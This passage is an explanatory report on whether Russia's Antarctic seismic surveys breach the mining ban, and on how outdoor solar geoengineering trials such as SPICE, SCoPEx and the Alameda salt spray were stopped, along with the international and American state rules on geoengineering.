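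The protocol allows research but defines neither research nor prospecting. The 1988 minerals convention defined prospecting as work to identify areas "of mineral resource potential for possible exploration and development". Alan Hemmings, a specialist in Antarctic governance, says this is plainly what the Russians are doing. He is probably right under that definition, given the subsidiary's stated aims. But the convention never took effect, and its definition depends on a survey's purpose, while the same ship and recordings can serve both research and prospecting. In 2025, for example, researchers led by Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute used data that the *Karpinsky* had collected in 1994 to work out how an underwater plateau formed.

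An interest in minerals alone cannot make research illegal, or the American estimate for the Larsen Basin would be suspect too. A better test is whether a country shares what it learns. The US Geological Survey published its estimate, but Rosgeo's subsidiary stopped posting regular expedition reports after protests in Cape Town in 2023. The Antarctic Treaty requires countries to make scientific results available but sets no deadline, so Russia could say that it will publish later.

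Judges could test the Russian surveys as the World Court tested Japan's research whaling, by asking whether the survey routes and the handling of the data fit the stated aims. They would have a stronger legal basis than in the whaling case, because the protocol does not let each government set the terms of its own research. But another government would have to bring the case.

### How did other governments respond?

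A British parliamentary subcommittee considered the surveys in 2024. Klaus Dodds, an expert on polar politics, warned it that Russia's data collection could amount to prospecting. On May 8, Jane Rumble, the Foreign Office's head of polar affairs, told the subcommittee that "there isn't any evidence that would point to a breach of the treaty", according to the Environmental Audit Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024). Rumble said that extraction would need different equipment, and that Russia had assured treaty meetings "on multiple occasions" that the program was scientific.

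Daily Maverick could find only one such assurance from before the hearing, given in 2002. An early draft said that countries might use Antarctica's minerals only "in the indefinitely remote future", which did not fully rule out using them. Russia gave a second assurance on May 24, 2024, after the hearing made headlines.

The full committee was more worried than the Foreign Office. In its June 2025 report, it counted prospecting among the banned activities and said that the nature and intent of the surveys "cast doubt on compliance". It also wanted Russia to disclose all its data. But the committee did not say that Russia had broken the ban, and its press notice, reprinted in BATTLESPACE Updates' *Parliamentary Questions* (2025), warned of harm only "if substantiated". The government agreed to press Russia to reaffirm the ban on both mining and prospecting, according to the committee's notice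 on the *Government response*.

The United States sanctioned the *Karpinsky* in February 2024. Walters reads this as the first official recognition that the ship was doing more than science. That may overstate what the sanctions meant, because Washington was sanctioning many Russian businesses over the war in Ukraine at the time.

The treaty members took no collective action over the surveys. Daily Maverick's *Cold rush* reports that delegates discussed them in the corridors at their 2024 meeting in Kochi, India, but the subject was not on the agenda. The newspaper found no record in the meetings' database of any government challenging Russia over them. Russia had disclosed its interest in 2001, when it filed an environmental assessment for the ship that mentioned studying East Antarctica's oil and gas prospects. Other governments have had more than twenty years to object, and their silence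 makes it easier for Russia to argue that they accept the surveys as research.

### What can inspectors detect?

Inspectors could easily find a mine or an oil platform. It would need supply ships, fuel stores and many workers, and aircraft or satellites could spot it without anyone landing. Rumble's point about equipment is right to the extent that a country could not move from surveying to production unnoticed.

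A survey is much harder to police. The Antarctic Treaty opens ships to inspection where they load or unload cargo or people in Antarctica. A ship that leaves Cape Town, surveys the open sea and returns may never stop at such a place. Inspectors who did get on board would find airguns and recordings, but could not tell from them what the government meant to do with the results.

They might not even know where to look. In June 2026 Walters reported that the *Karpinsky* had hidden its location during its Antarctic work. After the newspaper sent Rosgeo questions about this, the ship appeared to sail away at 97 knots, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), a reprint of one of the reports. No survey ship can sail that fast, so the tracking data must have been wrong.

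The environmental assessments the protocol requires could fill some of the gaps, but Walters found none for the *Karpinsky* after the one from 2001. Asking for a new one would be an easy way to challenge the surveys without accusing Russia of mining.

### Politics since 2023

At their 2023 meeting in Helsinki, the members passed a resolution "reaffirming ongoing commitment" to the ban, according to the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Final Report* (2023). The United States drafted the proposal and 23 other Consultative Parties co-sponsored it. Russia could have blocked the text but joined the consensus. But the resolution is not binding, and Daily Maverick's *Helsinki Explained* criticizes the proposal for ignoring prospecting. A country that regards its surveys as research and does not plan to mine soon can support the resolution without giving anything up.

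Later meetings have mostly dealt with other matters. The Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2025), from that year's Milan meeting, covers bird flu, plastic pollution and tourism but does not mention mining. Members also failed to agree whether to give Canada and Belarus voting rights. Walters (2026) reported in *Hiroshima to Hazyview diplomacy cracks* that members split over Russia's detention of a Ukrainian Antarctic scientist at the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima. In *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*, Walters (2026) wrote that the minutes came out within a month, unusually fast for closed-door talks.

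Consensus has become hard to reach on conservation too. In the fall of 2026, the separate commission that manages Antarctic fishing failed for the tenth year running to create a new marine protected area (Heath, 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). Russia and China have repeatedly vetoed such proposals. Until 2048, however, deadlock protects the mining ban, because a divided membership will find it as hard to lift the ban as to create new reserves.

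Deadlock would not stop a country from leaving, and recent warnings have been about the United States as much as Russia. The Australian legal scholar Donald Rothwell argues that President Trump might abandon the Antarctic Treaty to claim territory or mine. The administration has cut funding for the American station at the South Pole. It has also moved to license deep-sea mining without waiting for international rules. ASPI's *Undersea mining push could echo in Antarctica* (2025) warns that this could weaken respect for the Antarctic ban.

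Muntean thinks that leaving would make no sense for the United States. It has shown no interest in making a formal claim, and it supplies its stations through countries that have their own claims and would resent an American one. This explains American interests persuasively, but governments sometimes leave treaties that serve them well. Muntean also wants the United States to support making the ban permanent, which would reverse its 1991 position.

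Russia also faces practical limits. Sanctions have forced its expeditions onto slower, costlier and riskier routes through South Africa, according to *Сквозь лед и знамя*, an article in the newspaper Izvestia (Sevryuk and Petrov, 2026). Russia is struggling to supply its research stations, so it is poorly placed to run an oil field in Antarctica.

### A strong ban or an untested one?

The best argument for the ban's strength is that it took effect before any industry existed to resist it. The whaling ban threatened existing fleets and coastal towns, but nobody's job depends on Antarctic mining. As long as the ban prevents exploration wells, no company can show that it is giving up large profits by obeying, so governments face little pressure to lift it.

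Past oil prices are weak evidence of whether the ban would hold if mining became profitable. From 2011 to 2014 oil mostly cost more than $100 a barrel, and no government drilled in Antarctica or asked to change the ban. This tested the ban only if drilling there would have been profitable at such prices. If it takes $200 a barrel, governments had no profit to give up. Even a brief spike above $200 would prove little, because an oil field takes many years to develop and investors would need to expect high prices for decades.

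The Arctic could provide a clearer answer if companies began to profit from fields there that were as remote and icy as an Antarctic one would be, and surveys showed equally promising rocks in Antarctica. If still nobody drilled in Antarctica, cost could no longer explain it, and the reason would be the ban and the other legal and political obstacles. If a government instead sent a drilling rig south or demanded a change to the rules, that would suggest the ban had lasted only because mining was unprofitable. The Arctic field that Russia priced in 2019 cannot settle the question, because its owner had already mothballed the project after American sanctions drove out its partner, Exxon Mobil.

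## Who stopped the outdoor geoengineering experiments, and how?

Opponents of solar geoengineering helped to stop three outdoor trials without a binding ban, whereas the Antarctic mining ban may never have stopped anyone. In 2012 the lead scientist of a British project cancelled a balloon test. In 2021 a Swedish launch company decided not to fly equipment for a Harvard University experiment, which Harvard gave up in 2024. That same year a city council in California ended a trial that sprayed sea salt into the air. All three trials were too small to affect the climate, and each depended on a public body or company that would lose little by stopping it. Protest clearly influenced the decisions in Sweden and California, but it is harder to say how much it contributed to the British cancellation or Harvard's decision to give up.

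### What were the trials for?

One proposed method of solar geoengineering is to scatter reflective particles in the stratosphere, as the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did, briefly cooling the planet. Another, marine cloud brightening, is to spray fine sea salt into low ocean clouds so they reflect more sunlight. Researchers have studied both mostly with computer models, which predict the effect on global temperature fairly well. The effects on rainfall, farming and wildlife are much less certain. Small outdoor trials can improve the models by measuring how particles spread and react in real air, and can also reveal what would not work, according to *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025). Talati runs a nonprofit that promotes public deliberation on geoengineering and served on the committee that advised Harvard on its experiment.

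### A balloon and a hose in Britain

The Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) project won funding from Britain's public research councils in 2010. Its researchers wanted to know which particles might reflect sunlight and how to get them into the stratosphere. One idea was to pump the particles up a long hose attached to a tethered balloon. To learn how such a balloon would behave, the team planned to fly a scaled-down version and release a small amount of water.

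The councils would pay for the flight only if the team met five criteria. Two dealt with safety, risk and legal compliance. The others required the team to explain the project clearly, think through how people might later use the technology, and consult the public. A panel of academics and one representative of a nongovernmental organization advised the councils on whether the team had met the criteria. According to *Solar radiation management* (Jinnah and Dove, 2025), a history of attempts to govern solar geoengineering, SPICE was the first outdoor experiment in the field to go through a deliberate process of this kind.

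The flight was due in the fall of 2011, but on September 26 the project postponed it for more public consultation. Later that day the ETC Group published an open letter against the test, which more than 50 organizations eventually signed. The letter came too late to cause the delay, although those in charge had expected such groups to object. The following spring the lead scientist, Matthew Watson, cancelled the flight, citing a conflict of interest over a patent involving a team member. Jinnah and Dove add that wider concerns about governance and public engagement played a part, and that people still disagree about the reasons. The patent might have ended the test even without a campaign.

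### Harvard's experiment and its committee

SCoPEx, the Harvard project, would have gone further than SPICE by releasing particles in the stratosphere. Its researchers, led by Frank Keutsch and David Keith, first proposed it in 2014. They wanted to send a balloon with propellers and 600 kilograms of equipment about 20 kilometers up. The balloon would release a few kilograms of calcium carbonate, less material than a typical airliner emits on one flight, and then measure how the air changed.

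In 2019 Harvard set up an independent committee to advise it on whether SCoPEx should go ahead and on what conditions. The committee considered safety, scientific merit, funding, the law and public engagement. It could not forbid a flight, but the researchers promised not to fly without its formal recommendation, according to Keutsch's laboratory. That promise gave the committee more power over SCoPEx than the whaling commission's Scientific Committee ever had over Japan's research hunts.

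The team planned its first flight for June 2021 from a space center near Kiruna, in the part of northern Sweden where the Indigenous Saami people live. This flight was only meant to test the balloon's steering, power and communications, and would have carried no equipment for releasing particles. By one estimate, operators around the world flew more than 300 stratospheric balloons in 2019.

The team had meant to fly in the United States. It says that its American launch company pulled out because it could no longer get launch services, and that the pandemic and other scheduling problems left no suitable American alternative for early summer. The Saami Council's petition page, *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard to shut down*, says instead that Indigenous peoples in the United States had stopped the experiment there. Tom Goldtooth of the Indigenous Environmental Network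 did rally opposition to a flight near Tucson, Arizona. Both obstacles may have been real, but only the team knows which one stopped the American flight.

### How did the Swedish flight end?

The Saami Council, which represents Saami organizations in four countries, learned of the flight in February 2021 from Goldtooth's network and the ETC Group, not from Harvard, according to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), a study of the council's campaign. On February 8, eleven environmental and Indigenous groups wrote to three Swedish ministers to object that a state-owned company was helping the project. In the letter, which appears in Geoengineering Monitor's *Letter to the Swedish Government on Planned SCoPEx Test Flight* (2021), they argued that the real danger lay "not in the research itself" but in a slippery slope toward using the technology. They also cited the 2010 UN decision as a "de facto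 moratorium".

The Saami Council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to Harvard's committee on February 24. In their letter, *SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation in Kiruna* (2021), they warned that solar geoengineering could weaken efforts to cut emissions and could do great harm if it stopped suddenly, but they did not mention the UN decision. They objected that the team had made an agreement with the launch company without, as far as the council knew, talking to the Swedish government, Swedish researchers or the Saami. Harvard had also picked the committee itself, almost entirely from people living in the United States and with nobody from Sweden.

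The letter also criticizes the team's view that a single research project should not have to answer questions such as who should decide whether to use geoengineering. The team had a point, since no group of chemists could settle that question before a balloon test, but nobody else was settling it either. The council wanted all such experiments to stop until there was "full, global consensus" on the technology.

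Keith disputed the complaint about consultation. He said the team had consulted Swedish researchers and the government, and had offered to meet the council after it raised concerns (Kahn and Levien, 2021, *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun*). The council's vice president, Åsa Larsson-Blind, said the council declined because it opposed the tests altogether, and people would see a meeting as a negotiation over how to adjust them. She accepted that the first flight itself carried limited risks.

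Several bodies could have stopped the flight. The Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned launch company, said in early March that the flight needed the committee's approval, but that the company would make the final decision on legal and ethical grounds (Swedish Space Corporation's *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021)). On March 31 it called off the flight, in agreement with Harvard, explaining that "the scientific community is divided regarding geoengineering" (*Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021)). The committee had meanwhile recommended that no SCoPEx research take place in Sweden until people there had been heard, and the researchers said they fully supported a suspension.

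The company therefore made the final decision, but the committee's advice would have been enough to prevent the flight, because both the company and the researchers had promised to wait for that advice. Neither the company nor the committee said that the flight was illegal or physically dangerous.

### Why did the project never recover?

*Sweden rejects pioneering test of solar geoengineering tech* (Goering, 2021) reports that Keith called the decision a setback and said the test could move to the United States. The test never moved there, and the committee never carried out its planned exercise to hear Swedish and Indigenous views. More than 30 Indigenous organizations signed a letter asking Harvard to drop the project. In 2023, the team suspended its work and Keith left for the University of Chicago. Keutsch gave up the experiment on March 18, 2024.

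People involved in the dispute stress different causes. ETC Group's *Another defeat for solar geoengineering* (2024) calls the cancellation a victory for civil society and Indigenous organizations. Keith said that critical news coverage and pressure from activists had made it harder to go ahead, according to Frumkin and Peng in *Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report*. Jinnah and Dove also mention technical problems, which are plausible because the balloon system had never flown and the team had expected that it might need more than one test flight. Opposition explains why the 2021 flight didn't happen much better than it explains why the balloon didn't fly in the next three years.

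The committee released its final report on the day the project ended. Lockley (2024) forwarded the committee's closing statement to a mailing list under the title *Final Report from the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*. The statement advised Harvard to set clear criteria for any future launch, consult people near the site and restore independent oversight if it resumed such research. In the report, the committee called governing experiments one at a time "extremely challenging" and recommended it only where no more standardized, central system existed.

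That August, ten members of the committee argued in *Science* that standardized or central oversight of such experiments, set up in advance, could reduce the tensions they had faced (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024, *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*). According to a summary by UC Santa Cruz, where Jinnah teaches, they wanted a public body that could enforce its decisions to lead this oversight, with some international involvement. Privately funded projects would also have to pass a rigorous scientific review.

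In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, Talati, a former chair of the committee, explains what went wrong. Harvard created the committee several years after the research began, too late to influence early choices, and critics accused it of existing to justify the project. The committee and the researchers also struggled over who should run the public consultation. Talati adds that Harvard had set up the committee for an experiment in the United States, which helps explain why it had no Swedish member.

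These accounts come from people who worked on the oversight and wanted it to succeed, but who are frank about its failures. Starting earlier could have answered the complaint that nobody had consulted the Saami, but not the council's objection to the technology itself.

### Salt spray on an aircraft carrier

In April 2024 researchers led by the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier docked at Alameda on San Francisco Bay. They wanted to test their sprayer and measure the size and spread of the particles over water. They planned to spray less than 100 tons a year, far more than the few kilograms SCoPEx would have released, but the material was salt, sprayed a short distance above the sea.

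City staff had approved the work, but the organizers did not tell the public until it had started. The New York Times reported that they kept the details quiet because they feared critics would try to stop them. They planned to involve the public only after the trial was under way, when the ship would serve partly as a place for visitors to learn about the research.

Local officials and residents learned the full scope of the trial from the news. The council paused it and in early June voted unanimously to end it. Residents worried about their health and the secrecy, according to Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024). One speaker at the meeting accused the organizers of going "to great lengths to avoid any public scrutiny". Independent studies found no harm to people or the environment, so the complaint about secrecy was better founded than the fears about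 health.

### Why were the trials so easy to stop?

Each trial needed something that only a few people could supply. SPICE needed money from the research councils, and the Alameda team needed the city's permission to use one particular ship. Harvard needed a company that could launch an unusually heavy balloon and bring it down on land, and had found only one that could do so in the summer of 2021. Campaigners therefore had fewer people to persuade than opponents of whaling, who have to persuade many governments. In Sweden they had to persuade one company or one committee.

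The people who made the decisions also had reason to listen. Public money funded SPICE, the Swedish state owns the launch company, and voters elect Alameda's council. Harvard is private, but it had promised to take independent advice. They all lost little by stopping. No town depended on the trials for income, as some Norwegian towns partly depend on whaling, and no company had sales to protect. SPICE came closest to an exception because of the patent, but the chance of private gain became a reason to stop the trial.

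These three trials are well known partly because somebody stopped them, so we cannot infer from them how often opponents succeed. In *Taking it outside*, Low, Baum and Sovacool (2022) looked at opposition to 21 early experiments in radical climate interventions, including carbon removal. At least one cloud-brightening trial, at Australia's Great Barrier Reef, went ahead with the consent of a local Indigenous organization, which sent an observer.

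### How much difference did protest make?

One researcher's published guess is that protest raised the chance of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points for SCoPEx and by 10 to 30 points for SPICE. The researcher had taken part in protests against AI and had spent only a few hours on each case. The main evidence for the SCoPEx figure is that the launch company backed out a few weeks after the Saami Council's letter, which the researcher misdated by a year. The researcher made the estimate before Harvard ended the project, so the SCoPEx figure applies at most to the Swedish flight.

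The numbers are too rough to rely on, but the ranking looks right. Even 60 points may be too low for the Swedish flight, because the committee called for consultation in Sweden after receiving what it called vigorous feedback, and nobody cited a technical reason for missing the June date. The lower range makes sense for SPICE because the delay came before the open letter, and the patent gave the team a separate reason to cancel. The end of SCoPEx as a whole is the hardest to estimate, because a project that had not flown in its first seven years might have failed even without opposition.

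### Good governance or a veto on harmless research?

People who favor the trials see a double standard. Researchers studying another climate technique put thousands of liters of lime-enriched seawater into a Florida estuary. Keith says experiments like SCoPEx are common in environmental science. Even the Saami Council accepts that the particle release might have had little or no effect on its surroundings. If officials had judged the trials only by their physical risks, all three would probably have gone ahead.

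Opponents care more about where the research leads. They fear that each successful trial will make a larger one easier to justify, and that the promise of a quick way to cool the planet will give polluters an excuse not to cut emissions. Keith takes the second fear seriously but compares it to the complaint that airbags encourage careless driving, which is not a good reason to do without airbags. This is a reasonable defense of research, since nobody can find out whether the technique is safe without studying it, but it leaves open who should be allowed to use the results.

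The Saami Council's demand for global consensus would in practice amount to a permanent ban, because any one government could withhold its agreement, so no consultation could have satisfied it. But consultation can win over people who mainly object to being ignored, as it may have done at the Great Barrier Reef. In Alameda, the attempt to avoid opposition became one of the strongest arguments against the trial, although some researchers worry that public engagement creates opposition where there was none.

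The launch company and the city were entitled to refuse the use of their own sites. But neither was well placed to decide whether the world needs this research, and no other body was responsible for deciding that. Their local decisions therefore effectively vetoed whole projects, mainly because the researchers had no other site ready.

### Did the research move out of sight?

The cancellations probably made some researchers less open. After the Swedish flight was cancelled, Keith said, "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". The Alameda organizers were already keeping quiet for fear of protest. The former committee chair who quoted Keith's remark worries that others will reach the same conclusion.

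The climate economist Gernot Wagner makes a bolder claim, that the cancellations left the field to less responsible people. He argues in *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment* (Temple, 2024) that when responsible researchers hold back, it leaves "ample room for irresponsible actors". Talati points to Stardust Solutions, a startup that has raised $60 million and disclosed little about its outdoor work. But Stardust wants to sell a patented particle to governments, and its investors might have backed that plan even if SCoPEx had flown. Open research also continues, with a British public agency funding five small outdoor experiments under an independent oversight committee.

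Better evidence for this claim would be scientists, money or equipment moving from a cancelled trial to a secretive one. In Harvard's case, Keith moved to another university, and the balloon equipment was due to be reused for stratospheric research unrelated to geoengineering.

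## Do international rules on geoengineering bind anyone?

Two sets of international rules deal with geoengineering by name. The 2010 decision of the Convention on Biological Diversity covers nearly every technique but is only a request to governments. The London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, binds its members, but its geoengineering amendment was still far from taking effect ten years after they adopted it. Neither stopped a company from pouring about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific in 2012, or an American start-up from releasing sulfur from balloons in 2022. National governments have had more success when they wanted to stop a project.

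### What the 2010 decision says

Paragraph 8(w) of the decision is guidance, though it sounds like a prohibition when read alone. It says governments should ensure "that no climate-related geo-engineering activities" that may affect biodiversity take place. But it belongs to a long list that opens by inviting governments to "consider the guidance below" according to their "national circumstances and priorities". The paragraph does not use the word "moratorium", and a later document from the Convention on Biological Diversity also describes it as "guidance".

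The footnote that defines geoengineering leaves out equipment that captures carbon dioxide from fossil fuels before it reaches the atmosphere. The definition was meant to serve only until governments agreed on a more precise one. Two years later, in a 2012 decision, the convention's members instead listed several possible definitions "without prejudice" to future talks.

The exception for research is just as loose, because it ties the "controlled setting" to Article 3 of the convention. Under Article 3, states may use their own resources but must not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond any state's control. On one reading, a setting is controlled if nothing harmful crosses a border, which would allow a balloon that releases a few kilograms of chalk. Campaigners who accept only laboratory and computer work can reply that the stratosphere is not a controlled setting because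 nobody controls it.

The restriction lasts until the science is adequate, so the choice between these readings affects how it could end. If "controlled" means indoors, researchers cannot collect some of the evidence needed to lift the restriction, but they can if the term includes small outdoor trials.

The United States signed the convention in 1993 but never ratified it. The decision's invitation is addressed to "Parties and other Governments", which includes the United States, but American officials have no treaty duty to consider it. Harvard's abandoned balloon experiment and the start-up Make Sunsets were both based in the United States, the only large country that had not joined the convention.

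### How often have governments repeated it?

The members of the Convention on Biological Diversity reaffirmed 8(w) in 2012, 2016 and 2024. In 2012 they noted that no single technique met "basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability", and that they had no common view on which body should control geoengineering. They had already said in 2010 that the convention might not be the best place for such controls.

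The 2016 decision reaffirmed the restriction. It also called for more research across disciplines on how geoengineering affects biodiversity, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental treaties.

The Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, reports that Pacific island states proposed the 2024 reaffirmation. They also wanted a paragraph about the effects of geoengineering on biodiversity and on the livelihoods of Indigenous peoples. The members deleted that paragraph in the final session, and the ETC Group says Saudi Arabia, an oil exporter, was the only country that forced them to. Consensus produced a firmer tone, since the members now "urge" one another to carry out guidance that they had once only invited governments to consider. But if the ETC Group is right, it also allowed a single country to remove a nonbinding paragraph.

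The October 2026 conference of the Convention on Biological Diversity in Yerevan, Armenia, probably changed little on geoengineering. A year earlier, campaigners had asked the convention's scientific advisers to strengthen the precautionary language on the subject. The advisers' draft only recalled the earlier decisions in its preamble, according to Fernández Pradel's *CBD* (2025), a report for the Third World Network. The conference adopted nearly 50 decisions. The convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists synthetic biology and invasive species among the scientific topics, but not geoengineering. In Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), an alliance of campaign groups complained that governments had postponed safeguards against harm from climate projects.

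The restriction does not seem to have been weakened either. On November 8, a week after the conference, the HOME Alliance (2026), a coalition against geoengineering, called on governments to "uphold" a "repeatedly reaffirmed de facto moratorium". It would be unlikely to have used those words if the members had just dropped the rule. The members next meet in Quito in 2028, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

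The alliance seems more worried about marine carbon removal than about solar geoengineering. It wants governments to keep marine carbon removal credits out of carbon markets and their national climate targets, and it warns that vague phrases such as "Ocean Climate Solutions" could become loopholes. The 2010 definition covers large-scale carbon removal, which many governments now count on to meet their climate goals. A member that subsidizes such removal while reaffirming 8(w) must believe either that its own projects won't affect biodiversity or that the guidance doesn't matter much.

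### Is pouring iron into the sea "dumping"?

Some parts of the ocean have plenty of most nutrients but little iron. Adding iron there makes plankton bloom, and the plankton take up carbon dioxide. If enough of them sink before anything eats them, the carbon stays in the deep ocean for a long time. In the 2000s several companies hoped to sell carbon credits for doing this.

The 1972 London Convention regulates dumping at sea. The stricter London Protocol of 1996 replaces it for states that join, and bans all dumping except for a short list of wastes. But under both treaties, placing something in the sea for a purpose other than "mere disposal" doesn't count as dumping, as long as it is not contrary to the treaty's aims. A company that spread iron to feed plankton could argue that it wasn't disposing of anything.

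In October 2008 the members of both treaties resolved that ocean fertilization other than "legitimate scientific research" was contrary to the treaties' aims, so it did not qualify for that exception. The resolution was not itself binding, but it interpreted binding treaties, which gives it more legal weight than the biodiversity decision. In 2010 a second resolution set out how governments should assess a proposed experiment. Under it, commercial interests should not influence the experiment's design, and nobody should make money directly from it. The whaling convention's research exemption has no such rule against profit.

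In October 2013, members of the Protocol adopted an amendment that would turn this into binding law. It forbids governments to allow ocean fertilization except for research under a permit. It also creates a list to which members could add other marine techniques.

The amendment takes effect once two-thirds of the Protocol's members have formally accepted it, and then only for those that have. By 2023, six of the 53 members had done so: Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. That was 30 short of the 36 needed. At that rate, reaching 36 would take about another fifty years.

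A government that did nothing after 2013 was not bound by the fertilization amendment, whereas under the whaling convention, a government that did nothing in 1982 ended up bound by the whaling ban. Few governments seem to oppose the amendment, but most have had no urgent reason to put it through their parliaments, particularly since commercial interest in iron fertilization faded.

If the amendment ever takes effect, extending it will be much easier. Members could add a technique to the list by a two-thirds vote, and the change would bind each member after 100 days unless it opted out. In 2022 the members began looking at four more techniques, including marine cloud brightening.

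### Two tests at sea

In January 2009 the German research ship *Polarstern* left Cape Town with German and Indian scientists and 20 tonnes of iron sulfate. The scientists planned to fertilize about 300 square kilometers of the Southern Ocean in an experiment called LOHAFEX. Less than a year earlier, Germany had hosted the conference at which the biodiversity convention's members asked governments to prevent ocean fertilization. According to the text that the ETC Group (2024) reprints, the only exception was for small studies "within coastal waters", which could not be used to sell carbon offsets.

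The site was in the open ocean. Campaigners protested, and Germany's environment ministry asked the research ministry to stop the experiment. The research ministry told the scientists, whose ship was already at sea, to wait while outside experts reviewed the environmental and legal questions. After about two weeks the reviewers found no serious risk, and the research ministry let the work go ahead.

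Plankton bloomed as expected, but small crustaceans ate much of the bloom, and little carbon sank. This finding was useful because it made iron fertilization in such waters look less promising as a climate measure. A strict reading of the coastal-waters exception would have prevented the experiment.

In the second case, a company owned by the village of Old Massett, on the Canadian islands of Haida Gwaii, spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds from a fishing boat in the Pacific in July 2012. The village had provided about 2.5 million Canadian dollars. The American businessman Russ George, who led the work, said the iron would revive the salmon and earn money from carbon credits. The public learned of it only in October, when the ETC Group and the *Guardian* exposed it.

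| | Under the 2008 biodiversity decision | Under the London resolutions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOHAFEX (2009) | Not exempt, because it took place in the open ocean | Allowed if it was legitimate research | Went ahead after a two-week review |
| Haida Gwaii (2012) | Not exempt, because of both the location and the planned credits | Not allowed, because no government had assessed it as research | Went ahead; Canada investigated afterward |

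Canada belongs to the London Protocol, and its own law forbids dumping from Canadian ships without a permit. Officials searched the company's offices in March 2013, and the company challenged the warrants in court and lost. No charges are known to have followed. The London members expressed "grave concern" about the case in 2012 and adopted the amendment in 2013.

The rules don't look strong in either case. The scientists had announced their cruise in advance and worked for a public institute, so a ministry could stop them with a message. The company told few people, and Canada could react only months after the iron had dissolved. The ban on dumping was binding in both cases, but that doesn't help much if officials don't know someone is about to break it.

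### Balloons over Mexico

In April 2022 the American entrepreneur Luke Iseman released two balloons in Baja California, each carrying a few grams of sulfur dioxide. The balloons had no instruments to show whether they reached the stratosphere. Iseman then founded Make Sunsets, which sells "cooling credits". For each credit the company promises to release one gram of sulfur dioxide, which it says offsets the warming from one ton of carbon dioxide for a year.

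After the press reported the launches, Mexico's environment ministry announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. It cited the biodiversity convention's 2010 moratorium and complained that nobody had notified the government or consulted local communities. This is the clearest example of the moratorium affecting a company. It had that effect because a government chose to act on it, and only within Mexico. Make Sunsets launched its next balloons in Nevada.

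American federal law did not forbid this. A 1971 law requires anyone who tries to modify the weather to report it, but they need no permit. In April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded details of the company's launches and said it was looking into whether they broke air pollution rules.

Make Sunsets' releases were far too small to cool anything measurably, so under the Umweltbundesamt's reading of the 2010 decision, the company could argue that the decision doesn't cover its balloons. But the company sells cooling as a service and wants to sell much more of it, and it does not claim to be experimenting.

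### Stardust and the British trials

Stardust Solutions is a more serious company. Physicists founded it in 2023, one of them a former deputy chief scientist of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, and it hopes to supply aircraft and monitoring along with its patented particle. In late 2025 it said it might begin tests as early as April 2026, keeping the particles inside a plane flying at about 18 kilometers. Such tests might well count as research "in a controlled setting". The company says it will not deploy unless governments ask it to.

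The 2010 decision does little to restrain Stardust at this stage, and may not be meant to. It would matter once a government became a customer. A government that belonged to the convention would have to explain why it was paying for an activity it had repeatedly agreed should not take place. The United States would have less to explain because it is not a party.

Britain has taken a more open route. In May 2025 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including five planned outdoor trials. In one, balloons would carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere and bring it back without releasing any. The agency requires an environmental assessment and local consultation before each outdoor trial. Britain belongs to the convention, and these conditions look much like those in the 2010 decision's exception for research. That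 decision may have helped shape how Britain does the research, but did not prevent it.

### The campaign for a non-use agreement

In January 2022 more than 60 scholars published an open letter calling for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. Hundreds of others have since signed it. The signatories ask governments to promise not to fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents or deploy systems that others have developed, and to oppose the technology's acceptance in international bodies.

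These demands are better aimed than the 2010 decision because they concern things that governments directly control, such as research budgets and patents. The promise not to deploy systems developed by others would take away Stardust's customers. But a partial agreement could make research less open. If only the governments with the most open research programs signed, the remaining work would be done by companies and by states that publish less.

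African environment ministers called for a non-use mechanism for solar geoengineering in 2023, and the European Parliament supported the idea the same year. At the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi in early 2024, Switzerland proposed a much milder step, a group of experts to gather information on the technology. Some African, Pacific and Latin American governments feared that the group would make the technology respectable and wanted the text to favor non-use. The United States, Saudi Arabia and others resisted this language. Switzerland withdrew the proposal. A similar one had failed in 2019.

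The two sides blocked each other for opposite reasons, so the 2010 decision stayed in place by default. The whaling ban survived its review for similar reasons, although the default there was a binding catch limit of zero.

At the climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, the HOME Alliance was still objecting to "multiple attempts to legitimize" geoengineering, according to *COP31 Slammed for Putting Risky and Dangerous Technologies Over Real Climate Action* (Global Justice Ecology Project, 2026). The conference failed to agree on its main decision. Two days after it closed, the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) publicized research finding that international law already weighs against using solar geoengineering.

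That conclusion rests on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious risk. The principle is a good argument against deploying geoengineering now, when nobody can predict how it would affect rainfall. It is a weaker argument against research, because warming is also a serious and uncertain risk. And because the principle only discourages an activity, each government can decide how far to follow it.

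### The American state bans

The toughest rules come from governments that had no treaty duty to adopt them. Tennessee banned the release of substances into the air to affect temperature, weather or sunlight in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana passed similar bans in 2025. In Florida, an offender faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000.

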